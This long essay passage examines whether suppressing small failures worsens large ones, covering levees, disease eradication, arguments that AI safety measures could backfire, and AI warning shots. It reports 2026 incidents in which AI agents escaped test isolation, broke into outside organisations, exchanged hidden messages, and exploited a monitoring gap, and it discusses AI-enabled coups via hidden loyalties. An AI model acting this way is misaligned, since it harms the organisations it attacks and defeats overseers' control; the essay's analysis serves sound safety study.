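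UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes how Nicholas Pinter and colleagues calculated flood damage in the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi. They modelled floods of several sizes, with and without the levees, and included the chance that the levees would fail. They found that the levees prevent about $51 million of damage a year, but raise the risk of flood damage for up to a third of the homes behind them, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levees also pushed up to eight feet of extra water onto Hannibal, Missouri. The district gained overall while some residents and neighbours lost, which is close to Short's worry about fairness.

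Government rules can encourage this building or prevent it. Larry Buss, a flood specialist with the US Army Corps of Engineers, explains in *Unnatural Disaster* that once a levee meets the standards of the national flood insurance programme, the land behind it is no longer managed as floodplain. Developers can then build as if the floodplain no longer existed. Yet Ding and colleagues found that the link between levees and faster building weakened and then reversed after the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws restricting floodplain development.

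A government can avoid a larger disaster without bringing back small floods by keeping the levee and limiting what people build behind it. Pinter would build levees only to protect existing property that is concentrated and valuable. The crisis-free decades of tightly regulated banking suggest that limiting risk-taking could work similarly in finance.

### Diseases that did not come back

Sometimes people nearly eliminate a hazard and no larger disaster follows. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's table of American death rates includes several examples, although they use it to argue that rich industrial societies are safer.

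| Deaths per 100,000 Americans a year | 1900–04 | 1920–24 | 1945–49 | 1980 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoid fever | 26.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Diphtheria | 32.7 | 13.7 | 0.7 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Measles | 10.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

Clean water and vaccines prevented many of the small outbreaks of disease, and the large ones disappeared too. People did not need regular typhoid epidemics to remain able to survive typhoid. Greater wealth and better medical care also helped, so the decline came partly from anticipation and partly from resilience.

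Smallpox is a harder test, because people did let their defences decay. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries no longer needed to vaccinate everyone, and most people born since then have no immunity. A new outbreak could be terrible, but none has happened because the virus no longer spreads in nature and could return only from a laboratory or similar source.

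Levees and fire crews stop most small disasters but leave the river and the dry forest in place, whereas the eradication campaign removed the source of the infection. Suppression is therefore most likely to backfire when the hazard remains, people respond by exposing themselves to it more, and nobody maintains the defences.

### Learning needs survivors

Bangladesh also shows how people who survive one flood can learn to prepare better for the next. Its deaths per flooded square kilometre fell significantly between 1974 and 2017. Ferdous and colleagues cite research that credits early warnings, better education and people's experience of earlier floods.

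The rule of sacrifice, that parts of a system can fail for the good of the whole, applies only if the whole survives. As Ord points out, an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to try again. The evidence from fires, banks and floods therefore supports tolerating some recoverable failures but not existential ones.

In his letter, Wildavsky considers a related objection, that a prudent person would take extra care to avoid the worst outcomes. He replies that a proper risk assessment already multiplies the probability of an outcome by how bad it would be, so extra caution counts the same harm twice. This is a fair point about the calculation, but someone who follows his method and thinks extinction is enormously bad will still give even a small chance of it great weight.

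Wildavsky would probably have rejected the largest estimates of how bad extinction would be. He complained that treating future people as a "current constituency" can give infinite value to one person's preference, extended forever, and so penalise the living. That counts against Bostrom's astronomical figures, but extinction would also kill everyone alive, which is bad enough to justify a good deal of prevention. Wildavsky's policy of resilience would still guard against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they arose. A person can accept most of his argument and still count existential risks among the few dangers to prevent.

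Small failures might still help prevent existential ones if they reveal the same faults and stay small. A health service can learn how to stop a pandemic from a local outbreak, but not from a bankruptcy. Minor AI accidents would have to meet the same two conditions to serve as warnings.

### When complexity is the danger

In a closely connected world, people may not know which failures will stay small. Manheim (2020), in *The fragile world hypothesis*, argues that a certain kind of complexity makes civilisation fragile, and that this fragility could itself be a source of existential risk. According to EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the strong form of his claim is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

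Manheim is concerned with failures that interact, whereas most accounts of existential risk start with a particular threat, such as an engineered virus. A long power cut, for example, might stop water pumps, phones and payments, and engineers would need all three to restore the power. Manheim treats fragility as a possible case of Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns the dangers that technological progress brings by default.

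Preventing small failures could add to this fragility. Hospitals and shops keep generators and cash when power cuts are common. They have less reason to do so when the supply is nearly perfect, so a rare long failure does more damage. This is the levee problem again, except that the exposure is spread across the whole economy and no map shows where it is.

The EA Forum page also describes a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which collapse isn't inevitable but might be about as serious a concern as extinction. Survivors could find it very difficult to rebuild modern technology, might have to do so repeatedly, and might end up with worse values than people have now. If civilization had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering from five in a row would be 0.9^5, or about 59%.

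The falling death rates in the American table are some evidence against Manheim's argument, since they show a society getting better at handling familiar dangers as it grew more complex. But they are weak evidence of how that society would handle a shock that disabled many systems at once, because the record contains no such shock.

Wildavsky's preference for variety offers a partial remedy. Short points out that backups work only if they fail independently, and in complex, closely linked systems they often don't. A country could reduce this problem by keeping some of its systems separate, with their own power, supplies and staff. This would make them less efficient every year, and nobody would see the benefit until something went badly wrong.

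## Does AI need small accidents to avoid a large one?

A small AI accident could help prevent a catastrophe if it stayed small and revealed the faults that would cause the larger one. In "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that safety measures could make AI more dangerous, because a system that avoids early failures will be more powerful when it eventually fails.

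Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. If she falls early, she will only break a few bones, but if she falls from higher up, she may die, so giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

The version about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a safety failure at some point.
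2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work. They present the argument as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

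They don't apply it to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't produce more powerful burglars. Maintenance checklists may have led to larger aircraft and therefore deadlier crashes, but the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

### Which premise carries the conclusion

Suppose AI passes through three stages of power. A failure kills 10,000 people at the first stage, 100,000 at the second and one million at the third. Without safety measures, the chance that the first failure comes at each stage is 60%, 30% and 10%. With safety measures, it is 10%, 30% and 60%. If the first failure ends AI development, the expected number of deaths without safety measures is

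0.6 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 136,000.

With safety measures it is 631,000, more than four times as many. The table shows what happens to both figures when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Expected deaths without safety measures | Expected deaths with safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI certainly fails, and the first failure ends development | 136,000 | 631,000 |
| Safety measures have an 80% chance of preventing failure forever | 136,000 | 126,000 |
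| Developers stop before the third stage | 36,000 | 31,000 |
| Development continues after every failure | 1,081,000 | 1,034,000 |

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Safety measures save lives if they have more than a 78% chance of preventing failure altogether, or if people stop before the most dangerous stage.

In the last row, failure is still certain, but development continues after a failure, and earlier failures don't change the chance of later ones. The million deaths then happen with or without safety measures, which only prevent some of the smaller disasters before them. So the argument also assumes that an early failure would stop development, as broken bones would stop a climber, but AI companies might carry on.

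In a LessWrong thread on the paper, a commenter objects that the main safety measure people advocate is to pause or halt development, which is more like persuading the climber to come down than giving her chalk.

The computer scientists Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, write that every security system eventually fails, and that a single failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance of recovery. But a system that carries some risk every year may never fail, because if the yearly risk starts small and shrinks fast enough, the total risk stays small.

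### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues call the denial of the first premise "optimism". They point out that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, since AI would become more powerful during the longer gaps between them. They give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve that fast.

Safety measures can only become so reliable, because they depend on regulators, programmers, off switches and other things that can fail. Safety also requires precision, and hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system, however, could do enormous harm by acting at random. Even if AI helped people improve safety as fast as it became more dangerous, the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to Superman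 and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but disaster follows if he ever falls behind, and the disaster is worse the later it happens.

These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that safety must be nearly perfect to be worth having. If a third-stage failure killed everyone on Earth, the threshold in the numerical example would rise only from 78% to about 83%, because AI without safety measures might reach that stage too.

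"Mitigation" means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures, such as developing antiviral drugs, but they doubt that mitigation could handle a final catastrophe, because undoing damage is harder than causing it and nobody can bring back the dead. Mitigation could also increase the harm by making the date of failure less predictable. If harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year five does 25 units of harm. If failure is equally likely in year one or year nine, the average date is the same, but the average harm is 41 units.

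But they concede that a measure which both prevents failures and softens them might be worth having even if it let AI become more powerful. In the same way, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

"Holism" considers what happens after the first failure. One holist argues that people would learn more from a serious accident than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb, and that people may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. The chalk argument works only if the climber starts again from the ground each time, whereas AI developers would probably resume close to where they stopped.

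Another holist thinks the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this far too speculative to rely on. A third says that if catastrophe is coming anyway, we should prevent what harm we can before then. For example, if a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village, we should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much deadlier.

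Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe, and that AI that seems safe may attract more money and bring a catastrophe sooner. This last point doesn't depend on the climber and has some support. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred say that the techniques developers use to align AI with what people want have arguably been crucial to its commercial success.

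### Could an accident serve as a warning?

An early failure prevents a later one only if it changes what people do. According to the warning-shot hypothesis, a limited AI accident would alarm people into protecting themselves against a larger one.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. A scientific barrier could halt AI progress, people could ban dangerous research, powerful AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They think a ban would be hard because AI development is a race that no single participant can stop. They therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means using AI accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban.

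They imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. No ban on AI follows, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have stopped building more powerful AI in time. This doesn't mean that people should have let the city be destroyed, since most accidents would do little to bring about a ban and all of them would do harm.

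Deadly accidents don't always stop a technology. The three philosophers credit the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. They expect an accident to have more effect if AI clearly caused it and no small adjustment would have prevented it. They also accept that small accidents are likely but unpersuasive, and that an accident large enough to persuade people is less likely and might kill everyone.

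People could misread the warning. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that companies could describe a deadly malfunction as a technical glitch they can fix. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

People could also forget why a ban exists. It has to last as long as the technology is dangerous, and the better the ban works, the fewer accidents there will be to remind them.

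Governments might respond with bad rules. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on using AI would probably not stop companies from researching it. When the ban ended, society would suddenly face much more powerful systems without having learned from using weaker ones.

Some dangers cause no accident that people can learn from until it is too late. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares them to the lead-up to a financial crisis. Banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but as long as they could borrow from each other, nothing happened that would have led to stricter regulation. She recommends testing whole systems for weaknesses, as central banks did with stress tests after the crisis.

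Vredenburgh also raises the moral objection that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the victims as a mere means of helping other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to their critics that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They only want people to be ready to act when one happens. This answers the moral objection, but the strategy still depends on an accident of the right size happening at the right time.

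Sterri and Skjelbred would prefer to use anger about jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban, because companies couldn't easily dismiss those losses as a glitch. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in an industry, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely.

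### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

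In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July another AI company, Anthropic, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest test to April. OpenAI could have learned from these incidents before its own test only if Anthropic had found and reported them sooner. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national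 AI safety rules*.

Both companies paused some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

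In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company said it had contained the incident, and it suspended training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had examined government websites in unexpected ways, and says this was the company's second pause in three months.

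OpenAI barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October), OpenAI says it built offline environments for training and testing and had its strongest models try to break out of them.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the models used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it.

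OpenAI also reviewed its models' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

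### What the companies learned

The incidents support a modest version of the warning-shot hypothesis. Both companies interrupted valuable work in response, and OpenAI rebuilt the environments in which it trains its models. But OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after 11 days.

Better containment also let OpenAI continue building more powerful systems, as expected from the third premise of the climbing argument. But an offline training environment is more like the handles on the rock than the chalk, because it both makes an escape less likely and limits what an agent can reach if it gets out of its own part of the system.

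The September escape shows that the companies had not learned enough. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model again reached a network it was supposed to be cut off from. But OpenAI seems to have reacted faster this time. In July, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. In September, OpenAI began its pause on the day of the escape, going by the date in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

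Many of the most useful discoveries came from deliberate tests. While trying to break out, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. The test revealed the danger without anyone having to be attacked first.

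Developers can therefore find many faults without accidents, much as stress tests can reveal a weak bank before it fails. But the accidents may have motivated developers to look. OpenAI ran its most thorough containment tests only after its agents had broken out, and nobody knows whether it would have run them without the breakout.

None of the incidents came close to causing the 10,000 deaths in Cappelen and colleagues' definition of failure. In each case people noticed the problem, stopped it and could repair the fault. These incidents are poor evidence about a system that could prevent people from stopping it.

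How much this matters depends on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people can recover from its failures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and compare them. It found that the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed on both questions, though both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. LeCun expected developers to improve AI gradually and find a countermeasure to each new danger, while Yampolskiy said that an existential risk allows no second chance.

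The repairs of 2026 support LeCun's view of small failures, but they don't show whether it would hold for a system much more capable or better at hiding what it did. METR and Redwood found one fault that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. If an agent used such a fault successfully, people might never learn of the incident, so the known failures probably make AI look easier to correct than it is.

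## Who would have to hold the power in a risk-free world?

If people can't count on small accidents to warn them in time, somebody has to be able to stop a disaster before it begins. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom tries to work out how much power that would take. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care, and it can't uninvent a technology once it has been discovered.

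Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imaginary history, some glass, some metal and a battery are enough. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but the banned physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate batteries and glass, but people would hide them. Sooner or later, hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, and the authorities use informants, raids and on-the-spot executions to prevent more bombs.

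The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that more than 99% of people condemn, and nobody can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

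Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. That would be terrible but far short of an existential catastrophe, and survivors could rebuild. A power that prevented such a disaster but became a permanent tyranny might therefore do more lasting harm than the disaster.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

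| Bostrom's label | His example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who have misjudged the danger | More caution by whoever goes first |
| Type 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | A few destructive people among billions | Extremely effective policing in every country |
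| Type 2a | Whichever country launches its nuclear weapons first wins | A few powerful states | Strong global governance |
| Type 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | Huge numbers of ordinary people | Regulation that every country enforces |

Experts can misjudge a danger, as they did in Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. They predicted an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

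Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it was safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. None of the competitors needs to want a disaster, and there may be only a few of them.

### Why Bostrom arrives at surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. One is to stop developing technology, but this would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours a more limited version, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This could buy time, but it wouldn't solve the problem if destruction stayed easier than defence.

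Changing what people want could also help when only a few states are dangerous, but it would do little about a weapon that anyone could make. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is unknown but lies between one and a million, with every tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That gap covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one of the six tenfold ranges, so the risk falls by only 0.3/6, or about 5 percentage points. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

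That leaves policing and global governance, which address different dangers. A state that could watch all its citizens might stop a lone bomb-maker, but it would still have reasons to attack another state. Better surveillance could even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. A treaty between governments does nothing about a lone bomb-maker unless each government can control what happens inside its borders. Bostrom concludes that handling black balls in general would require both policing and global governance.

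To show what extreme policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. AI looks for suspicious activity and alerts a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police team. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

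Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before building such a system, because building it would take years and the warning might last only hours or days. Governments also respond slowly to dangers they understand. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared nuclear war for decades, yet at the peak of the arms race they had 70,000 warheads between them. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that several independent groups must agree before anyone can see the recordings.

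### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not say whether surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He says that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

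In practice, he thinks it may be prudent to start with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous germs. These steps would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

Critics sometimes overlook these qualifications. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* presents Bostrom's plan as a supposed cure for everything, but a commenter correctly replies that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance. Even so, his argument gives governments a reason to build these powers, and they could act on it without his reservations.

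### A power held in reserve

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, set out a more cautious aim called "conditional stabilization". They call for drastic measures in time to prevent a catastrophe, but only if countries would otherwise cause one by failing to cooperate. The measures might be a singleton, intensive worldwide surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge.

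A power reserved for emergencies would be a great improvement on permanent emergency rule, if people could keep to that limit. But somebody has to decide when an emergency has begun, and whoever holds the power may have an interest in declaring one. They must also already have the means to act when it begins. A reserve power therefore creates a state risk of its own, because the cumulative chance that it falls into the wrong hands grows every year, even if nobody uses it.

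Bostrom and colleagues recognise part of this problem, pointing out that automated security could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. They also want power to remain widely spread, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. It would be hard to keep power widely spread while giving one actor the means to stabilise the world.

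### The totalitarian threat

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that world government might be worse than the dangers it is meant to remove. In excerpts from a draft book chapter, posted on Econlib in 2005, he asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao.

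Caplan thinks the key to making such a regime last is finding successors who believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to learn from them or fall behind, and learning from them exposes future leaders to ideas that weaken their belief in the regime. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep those ideas out. He therefore calls movement towards world government the great political danger, and anything that solves the succession problem the great technological danger. AI that let a ruler live on or copy his own loyalties would solve that problem.

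A reader of the draft reasonably replied that dictators often justify their powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which the ruler of a united world wouldn't have. A planned democratic federation might also be safer than an empire built by whichever country happened to win. But a ruler without foreign enemies could still point to terrorists, rebels or existential risk to justify such powers.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The estimate is from his finished chapter, which he quotes on Econlib (2008), adding that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. Spread evenly, the risk is about 0.5% per century, compared with Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk this century.

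The low figure covers every future, including those in which countries never unite, so it doesn't refute his warning. The relevant figure is the chance that a world government would turn totalitarian if people created one. If that chance were 10% and the tyranny were as bad as extinction, creating the government would make sense only if it reduced other existential risk by more than 10 percentage points.

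Caplan also concludes from the twentieth century that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Many countries that did little about poverty grew rich gradually, while some that waged total war on it starved. This is a fair warning about problems that people can survive while they wait, but it is much weaker against a danger that might leave nobody to benefit from waiting.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world state would have no other country to move to. Emigration saves those who leave and shows everyone else that a government is failing, so without it a world state would lose an important way of discovering its mistakes.

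### How a few people could seize power with AI

A permanent tyranny could begin without a world government. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed willing soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that need in three ways.

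A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots passed every test and then turned against the government after the army deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist them. Davidson and colleagues want rules against AI that serves officials personally, inspections for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group.

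These arguments are about how future systems could work, and no one has carried out such a coup. But they matter for any plan to make the world safe by putting the most powerful AI in a single place. Such a plan would reduce both the number of developers who could cause an accident and the number of people a plotter would have to win over or deceive.

### Hanson on a world that holds still

Hanson thinks a long reflection would require something close to a dictatorship, though its supporters do not want one, and he calls the proposal "a spectacularly bad idea". His main argument, quoted in the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that people make many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are too hard to reverse. The spread of cars and the decline of large families are examples. Stopping all such change for centuries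 would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

He also doubts that the reflection would end. After centuries in a static world devoted to discussing values, many people would see such a world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

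Another forum essay, *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, questions whether people would reflect well in such a world. Competition rewards those who see the world accurately, so a society without it might get worse at finding the truth. The essay's example is Japan under sakoku, its long period of isolation, which led to no great advance that the writer knows of. The essay accepts that competition may not help much with moral truths, which are what the reflection is for.

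Readers defended the long reflection in the discussion of Hanson's post. One pointed out that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly, so people can evidently live that way. The same reader considered an endless reflection better than extinction or a future in which economic pressure had worn away human values. Hanson disagreed about that last comparison, so the dispute is partly about what makes a future good. He said he would prefer an eternal reflection less than even an unregulated version of his "Age of Em", in which computer copies of human brains do nearly all the work.

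His political argument is strongest against a period of reflection that forbids every irreversible change. Ord and MacAskill mainly want people to avoid irreversible choices about humanity's whole future, such as how to settle space. A society could postpone those choices while its fashions, technologies and family life kept changing. But some ordinary changes might also permanently fix that future, as gradual disempowerment would, and people couldn't always tell which ones in advance.

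### Stasis and dynamism

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, takes the risks of AI seriously but objects to this whole approach to safety. She borrows a contrast from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). "Dynamism" is a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, while "stasis" is a regulated, engineered world where people value stability and control.

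Toner calls Bostrom's paper probably her least favourite on existential risk and thinks few ideas could be more stasist than worldwide surveillance. She sees milder versions of this attitude elsewhere in AI safety. Many people have assumed it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. In 2023, many favoured requiring developers to get a licence before training the most advanced models. Some also like to ask for a "theory of victory", which usually involves one project building advanced AI and leaves the question of what happens next for later.

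She gives three answers to people who ask how else to deal with black balls. First, if there are any, humanity is probably in serious trouble anyway. Second, the usual solutions would do harm in a world that has none. Third, many dangerous technologies are probably dark grey, so their danger depends on the society that uses them.

The last answer is the most useful, because it allows responses between doing nothing and watching everyone. The first is less convincing. If a black ball would probably destroy civilisation, a system that could stop it would be worth a great deal, and low odds of success don't show that trying is pointless.

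Toner also concedes that opposing control isn't enough to keep the future open. People could use AI to take and keep power, AI systems could take over, or humans could gradually lose the ability to steer their own lives. She wouldn't count a busy economy of inventive machines as dynamism if people were dead or powerless. But she thinks avoiding those outcomes by massively concentrating power would also be a failure. She offers no full solution, though she favours transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

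### Manheim's reply

David Manheim, whose work on fragile civilisations is discussed above, replied to Toner that an open society also needs a lot of stability. Game theorists have found that selfish players can learn to cooperate if they meet repeatedly under rules they understand. They can cope with chance as long as they know the odds. If the rules keep changing, they can't tell which game they are playing, and cooperation breaks down.

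A standard example shows how this works. Suppose two AI companies agree to be careful. Each gains 3 a year while both keep the agreement and 1 a year if both race. A company that breaks the agreement gains 5 that year, after which both race. Let *p* be the chance that the game still has the same rules next year, and ignore everything after the rules change. Keeping the agreement is worth

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p),

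while breaking it is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Keeping it pays at least as well only if *p* is 0.5 or more. If new inventions overturn the rules more often than that, each company does better by cheating, even though both would gain from lasting cooperation.

Postrel's account of good rules supports Manheim here. She wants people to be able to make enduring, enforceable commitments, and he thinks rapid AI progress would make that much harder. He also says people use "progress" for two different things. Building more houses and power stations changes society in fairly predictable ways, so governments should mostly allow it. Building AI smarter than humans could change nearly everything at once, so society should decide deliberately whether to do it, and the least cautious people should not be able to decide alone.

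He believes that some technologies lead to a state in which dynamism ends for good, such as extinction or a perpetual dictatorship. A temporary restriction on one technology could therefore keep more possibilities open than it closes, so his position is not just a milder form of stasis. But he does not describe the institutions that would impose such a restriction, and they would have to avoid becoming the dictatorship he fears.

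### Thiel on Armageddon and the one-world state

Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor and co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, puts the choice in religious terms. In private lectures in 2025 and 2026, he described humanity as caught between Armageddon, which technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI might cause, and the Antichrist, whom he associates with a one-world state. The Guardian and The Washington Post obtained recordings of his San Francisco lectures from September and October 2025.

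Thiel thinks such a state would win support by talking endlessly about disaster and then promising "peace and safety". The phrase comes from the Bible, where Paul warns the Thessalonians that when people say it, sudden destruction will follow. As examples of the kind of person he had in mind, Thiel named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt work on superintelligence. Thiel wants humanity to avoid both disaster and such a state, and he sees the slowing of science and technology as part of the danger.

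Without the theology, this argument is close to Caplan's warning, but it puts more emphasis on fear as the way to gain power. Frightened people do accept controls they would otherwise reject, and Bostrom himself expects that the public would support the Panopticon after a few cities were destroyed. But a tyrant can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so we can't judge from this argument whether AI is dangerous.

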